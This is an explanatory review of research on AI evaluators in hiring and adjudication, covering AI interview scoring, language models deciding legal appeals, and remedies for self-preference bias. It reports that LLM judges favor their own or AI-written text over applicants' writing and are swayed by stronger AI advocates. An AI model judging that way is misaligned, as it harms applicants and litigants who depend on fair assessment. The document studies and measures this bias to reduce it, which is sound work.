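The best evidence on how AI evaluators treat interviews comes from a field experiment with 3,296 applicants for three technology jobs in the United States. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool separately scored 1,019 interviews. Compared with the recruiters, the AI tool scored women and underrepresented racial minorities higher, and men, white applicants and Asian applicants lower. In shortlists based on the tool's scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher and the share of minority applicants over 7 points higher.

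To check whether the AI scores were fairer and not just different, the researchers looked at the applicants' careers a year later. The AI scores generally predicted who had a job, and how senior it was, at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and their opinion of the first answer influenced their scores for the rest. The recruiters also gave more similar scores than the AI tool did, which made it harder to distinguish between applicants.

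This is good evidence that the tool detected something employers value, but it doesn't show how well applicants did the jobs they got. The platform that provided the tool served over 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies at the time. If some of the applicants' later employers used the same tool or a similar one, it may partly have been predicting scores like its own, and a preference for certain ways of speaking would then look like accuracy.

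The interview format also drove many applicants away. Only about 40 percent continued when the employer asked them to record their answers without an interviewer, compared with about 68 percent when the interview was live and about 85 percent when there was no interview. Women were about 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interviews, which would offset some of the benefit of higher scores.

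Results for one commercial tool may not apply to a general-purpose model that an employer instructs to score interviews. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) tested nine such models on ten sample interview answers. Of the 4,600 ratings, 77 percent were "Leaning Hire", the middle of five grades. This similarity is partly expected, because the answers all came from one popular collection of examples. The disagreement between models is more worrying. GPT-5.4-pro always rated the answer about tough feedback "Leaning No Hire", while GPT-5.4-mini always rated it "Leaning Hire". An applicant's result can therefore change when a vendor switches to another version of the same model.

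A larger and better-known experiment tested AI interviewers rather than AI evaluators. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview, along with a standardized test, and made the hiring decisions. The AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, though professional recruiters had not expected them to do better. Job starts and stays of at least a month rose by 18 percent, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). When applicants could choose, 78 percent chose the AI.

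In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to better information. The AI's interviews were more consistent and drew out more facts relevant to hiring, and the people hired were no less productive. This supports using AI to ask the questions, at least for the one recruitment firm and type of job studied. The experiment doesn't show whether an AI would judge the answers fairly, because people judged all of them.

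### A language model as an appeal judge

Experiments on legal decisions compare people and models more directly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges and a group of law students. In one version, the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while in the other, the defendant mocked the tribunal. This difference in attitude was supposed to be legally irrelevant. The experiment also varied whether an earlier decision supported upholding or reversing the conviction. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction when the earlier decision supported doing so.

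| Defendant | GPT-4o | Federal judges | Law students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |

The federal judges' decisions depended heavily on how sympathetic the defendant was, while GPT-4o and the students mostly followed precedent. Each figure for the judges comes from only a handful of people, and GPT-4o's figures come from 25 runs of one model, which are not equivalent to 25 judges. Posner and Saran acknowledge that a judge might reasonably treat remorse as evidence about the defendant's state of mind. Even so, defenders of AI adjudication would hope for decisions that, like GPT-4o's, don't depend on the defendant's attitude.

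A second experiment supports the claim that models follow the law, but not that they are less swayed by sympathy. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case about a car accident in which the court had to decide which state's law applied. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, compared with 52 percent of 61 federal judges. Making one party more sympathetic had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the judges. The judges seemed to avoid the state law that capped the injured woman's damages. They applied it in 31 percent of cases, though it was the legally correct choice in 46 percent.

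Whether GPT-5 was the better judge depends on what judges are supposed to do. Legal realists argue that judges sometimes depart from a rule for good moral or practical reasons, and that the law develops and keeps public support partly because they do. One of the two legal tests in the experiment also allowed discretion, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate. Posner and Saran warn that if the realists are right, a model that always follows formal law could endanger the rule of law.

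This strictness could also favor litigants who reason as the models do. A litigant without a lawyer who explains why the result would be unfair may do worse than one who cites a rule and applies it step by step. That is appropriate where the law is clear, but in a close case the models could end up favoring a style of argument. These experiments can't test for that preference, because researchers wrote competent arguments for both sides.

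### AI advocates and AI adjudicators

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, varied the quality of the arguments. They chose 15 cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which appeal judges had disagreed, so that neither answer was clearly right. AI advocates wrote arguments for each side, and other models decided the cases. If the quality of the advocate made no difference, each would win half the time. The stronger advocate typically won 58 to 71 percent of the time, according to an extract in beSpacific's *Persuadability and LLMs as Legal Decision Tools*. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and over 90 percent of the time, depending on which model was judging.

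Some of this influence is desirable, since judges should be open to persuasion by the parties' arguments. Good advocacy also sways human judges, and we can't call these figures too high without knowing how much it would sway them in the same cases. But a party who can afford a better model may have a considerable advantage before an AI adjudicator. Because models wrote all the arguments, the experiment can't show whether AI judges prefer AI drafting to human drafting. The data are public, though, and could show whether an advocate wins more often before a judge that runs on the same model than before other judges.

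AI judges may also miss faults in AI-written legal work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared how GPT-4o and a human examining committee marked language models' answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam. The two roughly agreed on style and language. But GPT-4o gave much higher marks for the use of legal provisions and flow of logic, and largely overlooked weaknesses that the committee had found. The comparison included no human-written answers, so GPT-4o may simply be lenient toward all legal writing.

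These findings matter for the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, the main adjudication tool already in use. Its developers trained it on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 construction cases, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*. In the Association's early tests, it resolved disputes 20 to 25 percent faster and cut costs by at least 35 percent. It handles only construction cases without witnesses, but the Association expected to expand it later in 2026.

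No published test appears to show whether the AI Arbitrator favors AI-drafted submissions, though many parties probably file them. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) cites a database of 1,598 cases involving AI-drafted submissions with invented sources, and the database can include only cases where someone caught the problem. Since the parties never see the draft award, they depend on the human arbitrator to notice such a preference, but polished writing may sway the arbitrator too.

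The Association could test this with past cases that it did not use in training. A language model would rewrite one side's submission without changing its facts or arguments, and arbitrators would check that the rewrite had not strengthened the case. The AI Arbitrator would then decide the dispute twice, once with each version, and the testers would repeat the process for the other side. If the proposed awards moved toward whichever side had the rewritten submission, the tool would be favoring AI drafting.

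## What reduces the preference, and by how much

Users of an AI evaluator can try to reduce its preference by changing the instructions, the text it judges, the model or the number of judges, and researchers have tested all four. A remedy can lower the measured preference by making verdicts either fairer or more random, so a test should also measure the change in accuracy.

### Instructions and hidden names

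The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Xu and colleagues told three models screening resumes not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written a resume, and to "focus only on the quality of the content." The adjusted gap in favor of the model's own summaries fell from 79 to 30 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, but only from 82 to 61 percent for GPT-4o and from 72 to 60 percent for DeepSeek-V3. With GPT-4o as the screener, a summary written by the applicant would win about one comparison in five instead of one in eleven.

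The researchers did not report whether the verdicts became more accurate. Llama may have started to ignore polish, or it may have started to mark down anything that looked AI-written, including summaries that deserved to win. Other attempts to remove the bias with instructions have failed. In *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), reminding Llama 3.1 8B about self-preference changed none of the verdicts in which it had wrongly chosen its own news summary. Jadhav and colleagues found that telling an AI grader not to be biased did not stop it from penalizing non-native phrasing. An instruction is worth trying because it takes little effort, but users have to measure its effect on their own model.

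Removing authors' names is just as easy, and it prevents a label such as "your own selection" from raising a score. It can't do much more than that, because the screeners in the resume study and the judges in the main medical experiment never saw a name and still favored their own text.

### A vote with two small models

Xu and colleagues also took a majority vote among each screener and two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which had shown little preference for their own summaries. The gap fell to between 23 and 30 percent, a much larger reduction than most of the instructions produced.

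Much of that improvement would have occurred if the two extra voters had tossed coins. Two coins both favor the AI version a quarter of the time, and they split half the time, which leaves the decision to the main judge. If the main judge picks the AI version with probability *p*, then

P(majority picks the AI version) = ¼ + ½*p*

Replacing half of an evaluator's decisions with coin tosses halves any gap. GPT-4o's pick rate falls from 91 to 70.5 percent, and its gap falls from 82 to 41 percentage points.

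| Main judge | Gap when judging alone | Gap with two coin-tossing voters | Gap in the actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 41% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | 40% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 36% | 29% |

The actual vote did better than coin tosses by 7 to 17 points, but this may not reflect better judgment either. If both small models always picked whichever summary came first, they would agree every time and outvote the main judge, and shuffling the order would reduce the gap to zero. There is some evidence that one of them, Llama 3.2 3B, judges this way. When Yang and colleagues gave it pairs in which one answer was clearly better, it picked the better one 51 percent of the time. With answers of nearly equal quality, it chose a given answer in both orders less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choices. Its choices in that experiment therefore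 depended almost entirely on position.

Random votes can reduce bias without helping the people it harms. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of summaries, and the AI version is better in 70 of them. The judge gets 63 of those 70 right (90 percent), but only 15 of the 30 in which the applicant's version is better (50 percent). If two voters who choose at random join the judge and the majority decides, the 63 falls to 49 on average and the 15 stays the same. The bias, measured as the gap between the two percentages, falls from 40 points to 20, and overall accuracy falls from 78 percent to 64. Applicants who wrote the better summary still lose half the time. Random votes do help applicants whom the judge almost always rejects, raising a 10 percent chance of winning to 30 percent, but an employer could achieve that with a lottery. Xu and colleagues reported no accuracy figures for the vote, so we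 can't tell how much of the improvement is noise.

### Disguising the text

If a judge favors its own text because it recognizes the wording, changing a few words should reduce the preference. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an answer and gave a short reason, then compared its response with another model's. The researchers kept the pairs in which exactly one response was right. Before the comparison, a model other than the judge replaced two words in the judge's reason with synonyms. Thirty annotators compared 500 responses before and after the change and found no difference in quality.

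The swap made judges somewhat more likely to choose the rival's response when their own was wrong. Kimi-K2's accuracy in these cases rose from 28.8 to 32.2 percent and Mistral-Small's from 26.8 to 33.5 percent, so both still chose their own wrong response about two-thirds of the time. Across all pairs, including those where the judge's own response was right, accuracy rose for six of nine judges. The changes ranged from a 5.35 percent gain for Llama 3.1 8B to a 2.8 percent loss for DeepSeek-V3. Llama's gain is hard to attribute to reduced favoritism, because Roytburg and colleagues found no self-preference in that model on the same questions once they compared its own wrong answers with stand-ins.

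Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase its rival's response, so that both responses were in the judge's style. Judges identified their own responses more often and wrongly chose them more often, although Mahbub and Feng had expected the preference to shrink further. With the difference in style gone, the judges apparently picked the response they agreed with, a preference that rewording can't correct.

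The two-word swap would also be hard to use in hiring, because it changes only text the judge wrote, and an employer doesn't know which resumes a model wrote. The employer could instead have a model rewrite every resume in one style. That should weaken a preference for AI prose, since all the resumes would have it, but the rewriting could exaggerate applicants' claims, as some of the polishing did in the resume study.

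### Changing the model's internal activity

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to correct the preference directly. Barzdukas and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's, and used the majority verdict of three outside models as the standard of quality. They recorded Llama's internal activity during biased and unbiased verdicts, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other to get a steering vector, a list of numbers they added to Llama's activity while it judged. They made a second vector by adjusting the numbers step by step until the desired verdicts became more likely. For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama on examples of biased and correct verdicts.

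The table shows how many verdicts each method reversed. The results for the vectors come from tests that hid the authors' names.

| Method | Wrong choices of its own summary | Right choices of its own summary | Right choices of the rival's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimized vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The vectors corrected nearly all the biased verdicts, but they also reversed many correct ones. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts: 20 wrongly favor its own summary, 40 rightly favor its own and 40 rightly favor the rival's. The averaged vector would correct 19 verdicts and reverse 44 correct ones, so the number of correct verdicts would fall from 80 to 55. The vector mostly makes the model choose the other summary, whichever is better. Fine-tuning would correct only 10 verdicts but reverse just 8 correct ones, raising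 the total to 82. It is the only method that improves accuracy in this example.

Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which most employers and schools don't have because the developers of many leading models don't release the weights. Several of the same researchers later devised the stand-in test and warned that such remedies may treat a judge's general errors as self-preference.

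### Breaking the verdict into smaller questions

A checklist replaces one overall verdict with several yes-or-no questions. If one question is whether a bookkeeper has payroll experience, her plain summary and the polished AI version both get a "yes" and score the same. A pairwise comparison would force the judge to choose between them, perhaps on style.

Pombal and colleagues found significantly less self-preference with checklists than with pairwise comparisons on the same writing tasks. Asking the judge for a single score worked about as well, so the benefit may come mainly from avoiding a direct comparison. Some preference remained, and in medical conversations it was stronger on checklist items that described a fault or concerned communication or emergency referrals than on items about following instructions. Removing items on which judges often disagreed also reduced the preference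 on the writing tasks. For an employer, this suggests keeping questions such as "Does the applicant have two years of payroll experience?" and dropping ones such as "Does the applicant communicate professionally?"

Yang and colleagues split each pairwise comparison into five. The judge chose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that won most of these comparisons won overall. This was meant to stop one appealing feature, such as familiar formatting, from deciding the verdict. The researchers tested the method on four judges with a strong self-preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat had originally chosen its own answer in both presentation orders in 74 percent of pairs of nearly equal quality, compared with 43 percent for other models' answers in similar pairs. The new method reduced this 31-point difference by 70 percent, to about 9 points. The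 average reduction for the four judges was 31.5 percent, so the other three averaged less than 20 percent.

The evidence on accuracy is better for this method than for the vote with small models. Yang and colleagues report that the judges remained about as good as before at telling much better answers from much worse ones. But that check doesn't cover close pairs, where a preference distorts judgments most. The method also takes more computation because each comparison requires five choices in each order.

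Asking a judge to reason before it answers is a less dependable way to reduce self-preference. In tests by Yang and colleagues, it sometimes raised self-preference slightly. Roytburg and colleagues found that it helped some judges but increased the preference in several Qwen models. In one of Pombal and colleagues' tests, more reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 84 to 92 percent. But the model went from wrongly passing its own failed items about as often as unrelated models' failed items to doing so about 1.6 times as often. This could happen if reasoning removed more of its mistakes about other models' answers than about its own. A user might reasonably accept the stronger self-preference because accuracy improved.

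### Panels from several developers

Judges from different developers can cancel out one another's preferences when they favor different text. Suppose three judges each add nine points to text from their own developer's models and nothing to other text. If a panel averages their scores, text from each of the three developers gains three points, so none has an advantage over the other two.

Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges from five model families. On the coding tests, the self-preference ratio (1 means no preference) fell from about 20 to 4.2 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. On the writing tasks, none of the reductions was large enough to rule out chance. A preference survives partly because the judges make some of the same mistakes. On items that every answer had failed, they agreed more often than chance would explain, so they tended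 to pass the same faulty work.

The makeup of a panel also affects which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues started with a balanced panel of four model families, then tested panels in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates. The winner changed in 18.5 percent of comparisons. They recommend that no candidate's family dominate the panel. They also recommend running every comparison in both orders. In their data, 55 percent of verdicts reversed when the two answers swapped places. Running both orders keeps the order of the answers from deciding the winner, but every reversal then counts as a tie.

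A majority vote can't cancel a preference that every panel member shares, and can make it stronger. Alone, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 chose their own summaries over the applicants' in 91, 89 and 86 percent of comparisons. If each favored any AI version as strongly as its own, and they decided independently, a majority of the three would choose the AI version more than 96 percent of the time. If they tended to agree, voting would make less difference, but the panel would still strongly favor AI text. A balanced panel has one judge related to each developer's text, but none related to text a person wrote. Voting reduced the gap in the resume study because the two extra voters were weak judges. Both were Llama models, so they added little variety.

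Users could instead look for a judge with little preference for its own answers. Among the 20 models that Yang and colleagues tested, three could reliably tell when one answer was much better than another and treated their own answers about the same as other models' answers. The strongest models were not necessarily the fairest, so a model's reputation is a poor guide. But this test compared AI answers only with other AI answers, so these three judges may still favor AI prose over human prose.

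### Remedies for human evaluators

Employers have a better-tested remedy for human interviewers, the structured interview. Every applicant answers the same questions, and the interviewer rates each answer on a fixed scale. *Are Highly Structured Job Interviews Resistant to Demographic Similarity Effects?* (McCarthy, Van Iddekinge and Campion, 2010) examined such interviews with nearly 20,000 applicants for a managerial job. Sharing the interviewer's race or gender made no difference to an applicant's ratings. The study had no unstructured interviews for comparison, so it doesn't show how much bias the structure removed.

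Structure also makes interviews more accurate. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimated the correlation between interview ratings and later job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Checklists and separate comparisons add structure to AI judging, but researchers have not shown that they improve AI judges' predictions of job performance by a comparable amount.

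Anonymous review clearly reduces people's preference for prestigious names. *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) studied a computer science conference at which two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and two could not. Compared with reviewers who could not see the names, those who could had 1.63 times the odds of recommending a paper by a famous author, 1.58 times the odds for a paper from a top university and 2.10 times the odds for a paper from a top company.

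Removing names can also hurt the candidates it is meant to protect. In *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon found that French firms in a voluntary trial became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when resumes had no names. The firms that volunteered may already have been making allowances for weaker resumes from minority candidates, which anonymity prevented. Removing names helps when people are reacting to who the author is, but it does less for AI judges because they react mainly to the text.

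### A practical audit

An employer can find out whether its own screener has the preference by changing who wrote the application and keeping the content fixed. It could start with 200 past applications that people wrote without AI. The screener's own model and a model from another developer would each rewrite every application without adding or removing claims, and a person would check the results and discard versions that changed a fact. Comparing how the screener rates the two AI versions would show whether it favors its own model's text or AI prose in general.

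The employer should test the complete system, including the job description and the real passing score, because a preference in isolated paragraphs may not affect who gets an interview. It should also run each version several times to see how much scores vary by chance. Suppose 30 of the 200 applicants pass only with the AI version and 10 pass only with their own. The AI version then raises the pass rate by 10 percentage points, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely if the screener had no preference.

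The next step is to find out whether the AI versions deserved to do better. Several recruiters would compare each pair with the same information as the screener, and without knowing who wrote which version. The most useful pairs are those in which the recruiters prefer the applicant's version. With 60 such pairs, the employer can estimate the screener's rate of disagreement with the recruiters to within about 13 percentage points. AI judges from other developers can help show whether the screener's preferences are unusual, but they can't replace the recruiters.

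The employer can then apply a remedy and repeat the test, recording both the gap in pass rates and how often the screener agrees with the recruiters. If the remedy adds voters, the employer should also run the vote with random choices in place of the added voters' choices, because extra voters that do no better than random choices are not worth paying for.
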